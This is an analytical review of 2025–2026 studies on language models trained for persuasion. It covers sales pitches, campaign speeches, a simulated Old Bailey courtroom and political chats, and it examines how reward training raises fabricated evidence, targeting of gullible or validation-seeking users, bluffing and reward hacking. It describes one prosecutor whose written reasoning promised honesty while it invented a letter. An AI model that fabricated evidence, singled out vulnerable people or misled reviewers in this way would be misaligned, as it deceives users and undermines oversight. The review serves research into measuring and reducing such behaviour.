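The pharmacy example assumed that misleading messages do better in tests than honest ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write texts that a simulated audience preferred, then counted how often the texts contained invented facts and other doubtful content. Such content usually became more common after training. Some of the increases are too large to be due to chance, but one of the increases reported in the abstract amounts to about three texts in a thousand.

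According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), the title goes back to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander used Moloch, a god said to demand child sacrifice, as a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

### Three contests

The models turned product descriptions into one-paragraph sales pitches, candidates' biographies into short campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts meant to get likes. El and Zou used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

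Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the audience by playing film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two texts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the texts that the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what audience members thought of the texts. A model can learn more from a comment than from a choice alone. For example, if a shopper complains that a pitch doesn't mention the material, the model can learn that shoppers want to know it. A training run took one or two hours on one graphics processor, so even a small company could afford it.

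### Wins and misconduct

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version. In the table, a gain of 6.3 means the trained model won 56.3% of the contests instead of half. Where a cell has two gains, the first is for imitation alone and the second is for imitation plus comments.

| Task and what was counted | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after imitation | Flagged after imitation plus comments |
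|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 23.0% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
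| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The strongest evidence of harm is that the share of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures almost tripled. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. In a sales example, the model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone.

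Llama's posts, by contrast, won more contests after training and contained fewer invented figures. Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the idea of a bargain either, because misrepresentation rose while the win rate hardly changed.

### What the percentages hide

El and Zou report in their abstract that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, a figure one reader of the Language Log post mocked for its precision. This corresponds to the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. With the second audience described below, Qwen again ended at 4.8% after learning from comments, but the reported rise was only 77% because the untrained model started at 2.7%.

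The abstract also pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales were simulated, and the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise was in the version trained with comments, whose rate went from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou measured each rate three times, getting 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54% before training and 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54% after, so most of the rise comes from one low result before training. The abstract's election figures also mix models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

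To check their results, El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models beat their untrained versions in every task. Populist language and misrepresentation again rose in all cases, but seven of the 20 misconduct rates fell, including most of those for social media. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the audience and the kind of misconduct.

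Some of the variation has nothing to do with training. Untrained Llama invented figures in 7.8% of posts in the first set of experiments and 5.9% in the second, although its instructions didn't mention the audience. That relative drop of about 25% is as large as many of the changes that El and Zou attribute to training. Different samples of articles or different settings might explain it.

The extra misconduct also can't explain most of the wins. If every additional pitch flagged as misrepresentation in Llama's 2.60% had won its contest, where an honest pitch would have won half the time, the win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points. It actually rose by 5.9. For Qwen's posts, the same calculation accounts for at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained. Unless the trained models also misled the audience in ways that nobody counted, a company could discard every flagged text and keep most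 of the benefit. A direct test would compare the win rates of flagged and unflagged texts, which would give the selection advantage *w* from the pharmacy example.

### How the misconduct was counted

GPT-4o labelled the texts by answering a fixed question for each kind of misconduct. For disinformation, it checked whether a text introduced numbers that weren't in the source. A post that blames the wrong group for a bombing would pass if it contained no new numbers. For populism, it checked for charged phrases such as "take back", which needn't be false or manipulative.

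The oddest question is the one for sales, where El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether the pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive business conduct. A pitch that invents a silicone case is deceptive, but it doesn't recommend deception to anyone. GPT-4o may have understood what they meant, but a plainer question would have been whether each claim in the pitch appears in the product description.

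People checked 100 of the labels, 20 for each question, and agreed with 88. GPT-4o did worst on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten cases that people identified. The check is too small to confirm rates of 1 or 2%. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 100, those mistakes could account for Qwen's entire starting rate in sales, and a check of ten honest pitches would usually miss them. A constant error rate wouldn't explain an increase after training, but GPT-4o could raise more false alarms if training made the pitches more enthusiastic.

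### Instructions to be truthful

The rises happened even though all three writing prompts told the model to stay faithful to its source, as a cautious company's prompts would. Only the audience's choices determined which texts the model learned from, and the audience's instructions didn't ask it to check claims against the source, so a pitch could benefit from an appealing invented detail without being penalized for it. El and Zou note that real users have outside knowledge and may punish fabrication, which could reduce the effect.

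When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Would real people make the same choices?

El and Zou tested one trained model on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

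This is good evidence that simulated preferences can carry over to people, though weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. That calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but they concern only 49 pairs of texts. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between people's choices on the same pair would shrink the lead from 3.8 standard errors to about 1.8. The test also doesn't show that people reward deception, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have been misleading.

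Other research gives reasons to doubt simulated customers, especially when a seller applies pressure. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real chats between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a language model the beginning of a real chat and had it write the customer's next message. In one example, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?" A model then labelled both the simulated message and the real one. Among customers who never paid, 25% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

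The gap was widest after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers considered buying, compared with 45% of real ones. When Chen also told the simulator that it could lose interest, it became more resistant overall, but resisted too much when playing people who had gone on to buy. These results depend on a model's labels and come from one unusual market, where parents seek partners for their adult children. Still, they suggest that training on simulated customers could reward pressure that would drive real ones away. El and Zou's shoppers couldn't leave, because their instructions were to buy one of the two products.

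Simulated readers are also poor at predicting what persuades people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models that read other people's comments in a debate changed their views more often than human participants did, but in smaller steps. The models also failed to predict which comments people found most convincing. Simulating more readers doesn't necessarily help. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a test in which ten simulated personas ranked Upworthy headlines less accurately than a single prompt describing a generic reader.

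### Learning whom to mislead

El and Zou measured how often the texts misled, averaged over the whole audience. A year earlier, a chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues had learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. It recognised them from short background descriptions that made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other users seem independent. After training, the chatbot could give opposite advice in two conversations that were identical except for the user's described character. The targeting also appeared when traits other than gullibility distinguished the two groups.

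This chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding general safety examples to the training data improved scores on such tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers decided in advance which simulated users would reward harm, so the experiment shows that a model can find such people but not how common they are.

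Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model couldn't see which ones. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. That share rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the proportion of validation-seekers among the training users. It did not change when training included no validation-seekers.

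Asking for honesty hardly helped. The share of blamed posters the model sided with rose by 11 points among those who asked it to say so if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. But when the model could see each user's goal during training, it learned to target certain users, as in the earlier study. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other people.

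This makes it important to know what information the model in a message loop receives about each recipient. If a pharmacy's pipeline has data on which patients are anxious, it could end up frightening only them. Without that data, it would be more likely to increase the pressure on everyone, which is easier to notice but affects more people.

### Other experiments from 2026

Later studies of selling and bargaining agents have mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to get better deals made it less honest, even though the reward did not favour deception and a penalty kept the model close to its original version. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The training may have been too short, since Zhang and colleagues used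 100 steps.

Deception can also appear without any such training, and it doesn't always increase over time. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents running simulated businesses sent each other 2,583 emails. Of these, 12.6% were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email when stock was low or after receiving one, but the share of misaligned emails fell as the simulations went on.

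In all of these settings, it is hard to check every claim a model invents. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* by giving models a fixed list of evidence from old criminal trials. They found that training models only to change beliefs more than quadrupled the number of fabrications.

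## A courtroom game: training for belief change and trying to keep it honest

Wei and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Princeton University, based their experiment on real trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They rewarded one language model, the prosecutor, for convincing another, the juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor became very good at this but also began to invent confessions, witnesses and documents. Some safeguards reduced the inventions, but the safeguards that kept working also made the prosecutor less convincing.

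### The rules of the game

The cases come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which split trial transcripts from 1674 to 1913 into separate items of evidence, such as one statement by one witness. A language model labelled how strongly each item pointed towards guilt, and crowdworkers largely agreed with the labels. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of these cases and kept 100 for testing.

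The prosecutor sees the case background and the full list of evidence, while the juror sees only the background. In each of three turns, the prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replies and states a probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a "stubborn" one starts at 0.1 with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

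The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. If a stubborn juror ends at 0.7, the reward is about 0.6, whether or not the evidence was real. The prosecutor argues the same case several times, and if an attempt with an invented confession scores above the average, the prosecutor becomes a little more likely to invent one next time.

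Nobody told the prosecutor to do this. Its basic instructions were to maximise the probability of conviction but also to be honest about what it presented. The juror, however, was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". A juror who accepts this has no reason to doubt a false confession, and without the list it can't check one. Lying therefore works better here than it would against a defence lawyer. Still, a patient who receives a refill reminder is in a similar position, because most people believe their pharmacy and can't look at its records.

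### Why a fixed list makes inventions countable

The prosecutor's only information about the case is the background and the list, so any fact it states that appears in neither must be invented.

A language model, here called the auditor, counted the fabricated claims. It was unreliable when Wei and colleagues just asked it to find fabricated evidence, so they gave it a procedure. The auditor first matched the prosecutor's claims to the numbered items, then counted an unmatched claim as fabricated only if the claim added something specific, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. It didn't count far-fetched conclusions or doubtful cases, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

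The auditor also checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies, most of them from an existing taxonomy. Wei and colleagues class 31 as aligned, or acceptable, and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, and seven are coercive. These are the most important ones in the results:

- false information, which here means inventing evidence
- misrepresentation, which means distorting an item that is on the list
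- belief coercion, which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to arrive at
- procedural manipulation, which means misstating the rules, for example by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant

The list of acceptable strategies includes time pressure, scarcity, and appeals to guilt and fear. The pharmacy's message about what would happen to the patient's family would pass, although it is manipulative in the sense used here. The experiment therefore measures deception better than it measures manipulation.

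### What training changed

Wei and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 0.49 on average, and the larger one by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86. The juror started at 0.1, so it ended up 96% sure of guilt on average, even though some of the 100 test cases had much weaker evidence than others.

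Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained 4B model invented something in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a stubborn one. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by only a little over 25%, but that measure counts six invented witnesses as a single use of false information.

One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the next turn, the prosecutor presented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. The video could not have existed, because the trial took place no later than 1913. The prosecutor had in effect invented evidence to fill the gaps the juror pointed out. An agent that revises messages using recipients' comments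 could do the same. If patients write that they saw no reason to hurry, for instance, the agent might invent one.

In a forgery case, the juror's belief in guilt was already at 0.92 when the prosecutor added a forensic expert, bank records and a confession under oath. The prosecutor could gain at most another 0.08, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from adding more.

The fabrication carried over to tasks outside the training. Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on two conversations from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with known features, such as a garage or a garden. In the other, a nutritionist advises a tired patient using up to five claims known to be true or false. Both models fabricated substantially more after their courtroom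 training, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. The tests are narrow, with 211 combinations of house features and 28 of nutrition claims, but they suggest that a company that trains a model on responses to its advertisements should also recheck the health reminders the same model writes.

### Honest arguments score well too

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to find out which strategies the reward favoured. Some games used the basic prompt, some used a prompt that listed all the permitted and forbidden strategies, and the rest used prompts that told the prosecutor to use only one strategy. The total is consistent with one game for each combination of 44 prompts, two models and 100 cases.

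Some cases are easy to win with any strategy, so the researchers subtracted the typical result for each case and for each combination of prompt and model. If a prosecutor brought the juror to 0.7 where 0.5 was typical, the remainder is 0.2. They made the same adjustment to the record of which strategies each game contained, then calculated the correlation between the two remainders.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief, and their use increased most in training. But several honest strategies also did well, including logical appeal and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point). The reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so Wei and colleagues conclude that training can favour whichever effective behaviour is easiest to discover. An invented confession can be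 used in almost any case because, unlike a good logical argument, it doesn't have to start from the evidence.

These correlations don't establish that the strategies caused the change in belief. A forceful argument may contain both an invented witness and a clear chain of reasoning, and the method can't separate their effects on the juror. A more direct test would compare the average result across all the games in which the prompt demanded logical appeal with the average across all those in which it demanded false information, since both instructions were apparently used on the same 100 cases.

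The honest strategies suggest that such a system could improve without lying, which matters to anyone who wants to keep it. Cheng and colleagues had also trained prosecutors on these trials. They read individual games and attributed the improvement to strategies such as stressing causal links, anticipating counterarguments and using weak evidence more carefully. Given Wei and colleagues' results, those arguments are worth checking for invented evidence too.

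### Lying or failing to notice

A model that invents a witness might recognise that the claim has no support and make it anyway, which Wei and colleagues call deception. Or it might mistake its invention for part of the record, which they call hallucination.

To separate the two, they collected fabricated claims from three versions of each model: untrained, halfway through training and fully trained. They then showed 100 claims from each version to all three versions, together with the evidence, and asked whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked once as a plain question and once in the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupts and demands a truthful answer. A model that answers "false" can tell that the claim is unsupported, while one that answers "true" may believe the fabrication.

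Claims from later in training were easier to identify as false, presumably because they were more blatant. But on the same claims, the trained versions identified fewer as false than the untrained version did. All versions made more mistakes when answering as the prosecutor than when asked the plain question.

Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that some fabrication isn't deliberate. The test supports that only weakly, because every claim in it was false. A model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would therefore seem to have lost the ability to recognise fabrications. A prosecutor trained to win might also answer "true" in front of the judge for the same reason that it made the claim.

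*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The researchers trained a small model on logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The training sometimes rewarded bluffing, and with some settings the model learned to bluff almost every time. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe could still read the right answer when the model bluffed, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. Applying a similar probe to the courtroom models would be a better test than asking them.

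### Guidance and clean examples

The mildest safeguard is a prompt that defines all 42 strategies and forbids the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reward training, it reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model.

Wei and colleagues then also trained the prosecutor to imitate clean games. They set aside 200 cases, had a model argue them, and kept 614 games in which the auditor found nothing misaligned. When the examples came from the prosecutor's own base model, misaligned strategies fell by 19.2% for the 4B model and 27.2% for the 8B model. When they came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the drops were 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively.

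Most of this disappeared once the researchers began rewarding belief change. The models quickly returned to the forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples remained somewhat better than the others. In its written reasoning for one game, the prosecutor listed the strategies it would use and promised to make no false claims, which would have reassured a reviewer who read only the reasoning. The prosecutor then presented an invented letter, with a date and a story about how someone had preserved it.

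### Penalties

A penalty changes the reward itself. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game:

reward = change in belief + format bonus − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies used)

Suppose a false confession would raise the juror's final belief from 0.5 to 0.7. The prosecutor gains 0.2 but loses 0.3 to the penalty, so the lie leaves it worse off. If the confession would raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.9, the prosecutor has a net gain of 0.3. The formula also counts kinds of strategy, so a prosecutor that has already invented one witness can invent five more without a further penalty. A penalty for each fabricated claim would close that loophole.

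The table compares training with and without the penalty. The starting points were not identical, so the comparison is rough.

| Training | Misaligned strategies (4B / 8B) | Belief shift (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief change only, 100 steps | up more than 25% in both | +76% / +132% |
| Guidance and penalty, 200 steps | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty, 200 steps | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

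The combination in the last row worked best, giving the small models about the same balance of persuasion and misconduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Examples from the prosecutor's own base model added little once there was a penalty. But even the best combination gained much less persuasive power in 200 steps than the unrestricted models did in 100. A company that trained with a penalty would have noticeably less persuasive models than competitors that didn't.

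Penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because a prosecutor can stop announcing that guilt is "over 90%" likely without giving up any evidence. In the sailor's case, a 4B model trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples used only items from the list and still brought the stubborn juror to 0.82 by the second turn. But neither of its two arguments mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into another room herself. The game allows such omissions, and the taxonomy has no entry for them. A refill reminder could deceive someone just by leaving out that the pharmacy holds refills for 14 days.

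Abdulhai and colleagues have a measure that can detect some of this. A language model estimates what the listener believes about each feature of the house before and after the conversation, and the measure is how much further those beliefs have moved from the truth. If the house has no garage and the buyer's belief that it has one rises from 50% to 90%, the error has grown by 0.4, even if the seller only praised the parking. In 60 conversations, this measure agreed better with people's ratings of deceptiveness than a count of false statements did (a correlation of 0.79 versus 0.61).

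They also used the measure to compare safeguards for the house seller. The ordinary chat version of a small Llama model scored 0.49 for misleading the buyer and 0.53 for success at the task. A model trained to minimise deception scored 0.11 and 0.40, so its success score was about a quarter lower. A model trained only on filtered examples scored 0.25 and 0.52, which makes it the better choice if a partial reduction in deception is enough. Asking for truthfulness was unreliable. When asked, Google's Gemma scored lower for misleading the buyer (0.33, compared with 0.48 normally), but a large Llama model scored higher (0.75, compared with 0.67).

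Bottman and Oblomkov worked out roughly how much a reward has to favour honesty. Suppose a model must classify a program as "correct" or "buggy". Nobody checks an answer of "correct", and it always earns a reward of *b*. An answer of "buggy" must come with a test input, and it earns *r* if the program fails on that input. If such attempts succeed with probability *p*, their average reward is *pr*, and honesty should survive when *pr* is greater than *b*. With a success rate of 70%, the reward for a proven bug has to be at least 1.43 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

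In seven sets of experiments, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because practice improved the model's success rate before bluffing took over. But when the reward was much higher, with *pr* at three times *b*, two models made the opposite mistake and called about half of the correct programs buggy. The courtroom has no such clear-cut proofs, but its reward has the same weakness, because it gives full credit for claims that the juror can't check. Too high a penalty could likewise make a message writer drop true deadlines along with the false ones.

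### Teaching the model to spot fabrications

If models invent evidence partly because they don't notice that they're doing it, teaching them to notice should help. Wei and colleagues added a second training task, in which the prosecutor labeled statements as true or false. The true statements were real items of evidence or paraphrases of them. The false ones were earlier fabrications, or real items with one detail changed so that the model couldn't rely on length or style.

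The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned strategies per game as models without the extra task. Penalties, by contrast, reduced misconduct without making the models much better at identifying fabrications.

This is stronger evidence against ignorance as the main cause than the earlier test was for it. Training still rewarded inventions, and the models kept producing them after learning to recognise them. By Wei and colleagues' definition, inventions that a model recognises are closer to deception than to hallucination.

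### Safeguards for a loop that doesn't retrain its model

Most of these safeguards changed the prosecutor's weights. A pipeline that uses a fixed model, like PAME-AI, can copy the guidance directly, but guidance was the weakest safeguard. The pipeline could also include approved messages in the prompt as examples, but Wei and colleagues tested examples only through training, so it is unclear how well this would work.

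A penalty is easy to transfer, because the pipeline can subtract it from a message's measured result before choosing the winners. If the message with the 6 p.m. deadline gets a 12% click rate and the honest one gets 10%, a three-point penalty puts the honest one ahead. The penalty applies only to messages that somebody identifies as misleading, so subtly misleading ones could still come to dominate, as they did in the pharmacy example.

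The auditor's procedure may be the most useful part of the experiment for a message loop. A pharmacy could keep a list of verified facts, for example that it holds refills for 14 days, and have a model match every claim in a draft to that list. The claim "today until 6 p.m." would match nothing on the list, so the draft would go back for revision. A separate checker can block the message, so the discouraging result about detection doesn't apply here. That result concerned a writer that learned to recognise fabrications but was free to use them anyway.

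A list can't catch "We return uncollected refills to stock", because it is true. To catch it, the pharmacy could borrow Abdulhai and colleagues' idea and ask several readers (preferably people, but at least models) how long they think they have to collect the refill. If many answer "until tonight", the message is misleading.

Lessons stored as text can also be inspected and edited. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied a loop in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score higher. They deliberately used flawed rewards, including one that rewarded agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. The resulting instructions described this strategy openly. A model that looked for signs of it found them more reliably in these instructions than in the written reasoning of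 models trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers had the passages describing the strategy deleted, the bad behaviour decreased and performance on the real goal improved.

The conditions were favourable, though. In most runs, the researchers asked the rewriting model to look for exploits and told the model that did the deleting which exploit to remove. A separate check suggested that the instructions were still easier to monitor when the rewriting model was not asked to look for exploits. An overseer of real messages would have to recognise a harmful lesson without being told what it was, even if it looked as innocent as "patients respond to deadlines".

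### Small models, and a juror that isn't a person

The main results come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A 14B model showed the same pattern, but it is still tiny by late-2026 standards. A stronger model might find honest arguments that a small one misses, or it might invent more believable evidence than a surveillance video in a historical trial. Wei and colleagues mention a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers, so greater capability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

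A bigger concern is whether the model playing the juror changes its mind when a person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark replies that changed their minds. The models played the person who had posted and judged 3,016 successful replies and as many unsuccessful ones. They were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, when guessing would be wrong half the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an agreement score of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect.

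The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotion. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the people but 24% of the models, though such replies were rare. A prosecutor that trains on a model juror may therefore learn to invent experts and documents, while one that trains on people might learn to frighten them or make them feel guilty. Using fear or guilt in this way would be acceptable under Wei and colleagues' taxonomy.

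Model jurors have other quirks that a prosecutor could exploit. Cheng and colleagues found that the order of the evidence affected how often models convicted, even when the prompt told them to weigh it by Bayes' rule, under which order shouldn't matter. Belief coercion may exploit another quirk. Telling a juror that the probability is now 90% could work much better on a model that has to output a number than on a person.

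Using a juror that is harder to persuade may not make the arguments more honest. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and models that reason at length are harder to persuade. But in the courtroom game, the stubborn juror drew more fabrications than the neutral one because it demanded stronger proof and couldn't check what it was given.

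The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as both juror and auditor, so a distortion it fails to recognize could persuade the juror and also escape the penalty. Two checks reduce this concern. The safeguards showed similar trends with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, or 91% for the six most common misaligned strategies. However, the reviewers were checking verdicts the auditor had already given, which makes agreement more likely. The 30 games also came only from untrained models and models trained with penalties, not from the models trained only for belief change, which fabricated the most.

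A study with real people qualifies the persuasion half of the result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured the opinions of 835 Americans before and after they read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. An 8B Llama model wrote the texts at three stages of its training. The researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of arguments and trains it to favour the one that had changed people's minds more.

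Average opinion change was 0.10 after the first stage, 0.18 after the second and 0.19 after the third. The second stage increased it by 0.30 standard deviations. The third added 0.03 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.18 to 0.24), so it may have done nothing or provided a modest gain. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than a single neutral sentence.

So training can make a small model better at changing people's minds, but preference optimisation, the step most like Wei and colleagues' reward training, did not produce a gain close to the jump from 0.49 to 0.86. Preference optimisation reused a fixed set of old arguments, while the courtroom model wrote new ones and received a new score each time, so training could reinforce inventing evidence when it worked. Dalmiere and colleagues measured opinions and not accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether the more persuasive texts were also less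 true.

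## Political conversations with real people, and whether the effect reaches campaigns

Dalmiere and colleagues gave people short texts to read, and training a model on the arguments that had worked best added little persuasive effect. In a conversation, a model can also respond to each objection as it comes up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. One of their training methods made models clearly more persuasive but also made their claims less accurate. Later experiments found that AI can out-argue human experts in text chats, but evidence from 2026 suggests that much less of this effect reaches people in ordinary life.

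The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A chat with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, while a 200-word text by the same model moved them by 6.1. A month later, 36 to 42% of the chat's effect remained.

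### One reply chosen from twelve

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the simpler one, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. For the other, they trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

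Unlike in AdLlama's training, the writer's weights stay the same here, and the reward model selects which of the writer's replies the reader sees. This setup would be easier to oversee because the system can keep the 11 rejected replies. An overseer could check whether the chosen replies contain more false claims than the rejected ones, which would directly measure the selection advantage *w* from the pharmacy example.

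If one reply in 100 contains an invented quotation and the reward model always scores such replies highest, this kind of selection raises the share to about 11 in 100 among the chosen replies. But the effect doesn't build up from one conversation to the next unless somebody retrains the writing model on the chosen replies or the reward model on people's responses to them. The study completed one turn of a message loop, with researchers carrying out the steps in between. They trained the reward model on people's responses in the first experiment, then used it to pick replies in the other two.

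The table gives the average gains. The starting points (how persuasive the models were without each change) come mostly from the *Science* version of the paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

| Change | Gain (points) | Starting point (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best reply, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the best reply, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
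| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Imitation added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Using a reward model to choose the best of 12 replies helped small models a lot. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a large company's model or its safeguards. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their replies were more alike and gave the reward model less to choose from.

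Personalisation had the smallest effect, even though some methods gave the model the person's age, politics, initial opinion and reasons for it. The chatbots that learned to single out vulnerable users in earlier experiments needed this kind of information. If personalisation adds less than half a point, a campaign would lose little by withholding such information from the model.

### More facts, and more wrong ones

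The most effective of the eight prompts told the model to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Telling the model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to ask at length about their views first, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive, though researchers think well of both approaches. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

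Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 checkable claims across all the messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers independently assessed 198 of the messages. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims, where 1 is a perfect correlation. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so this check doesn't show how well the method worked on messages from the most persuasive models, which made many more claims.

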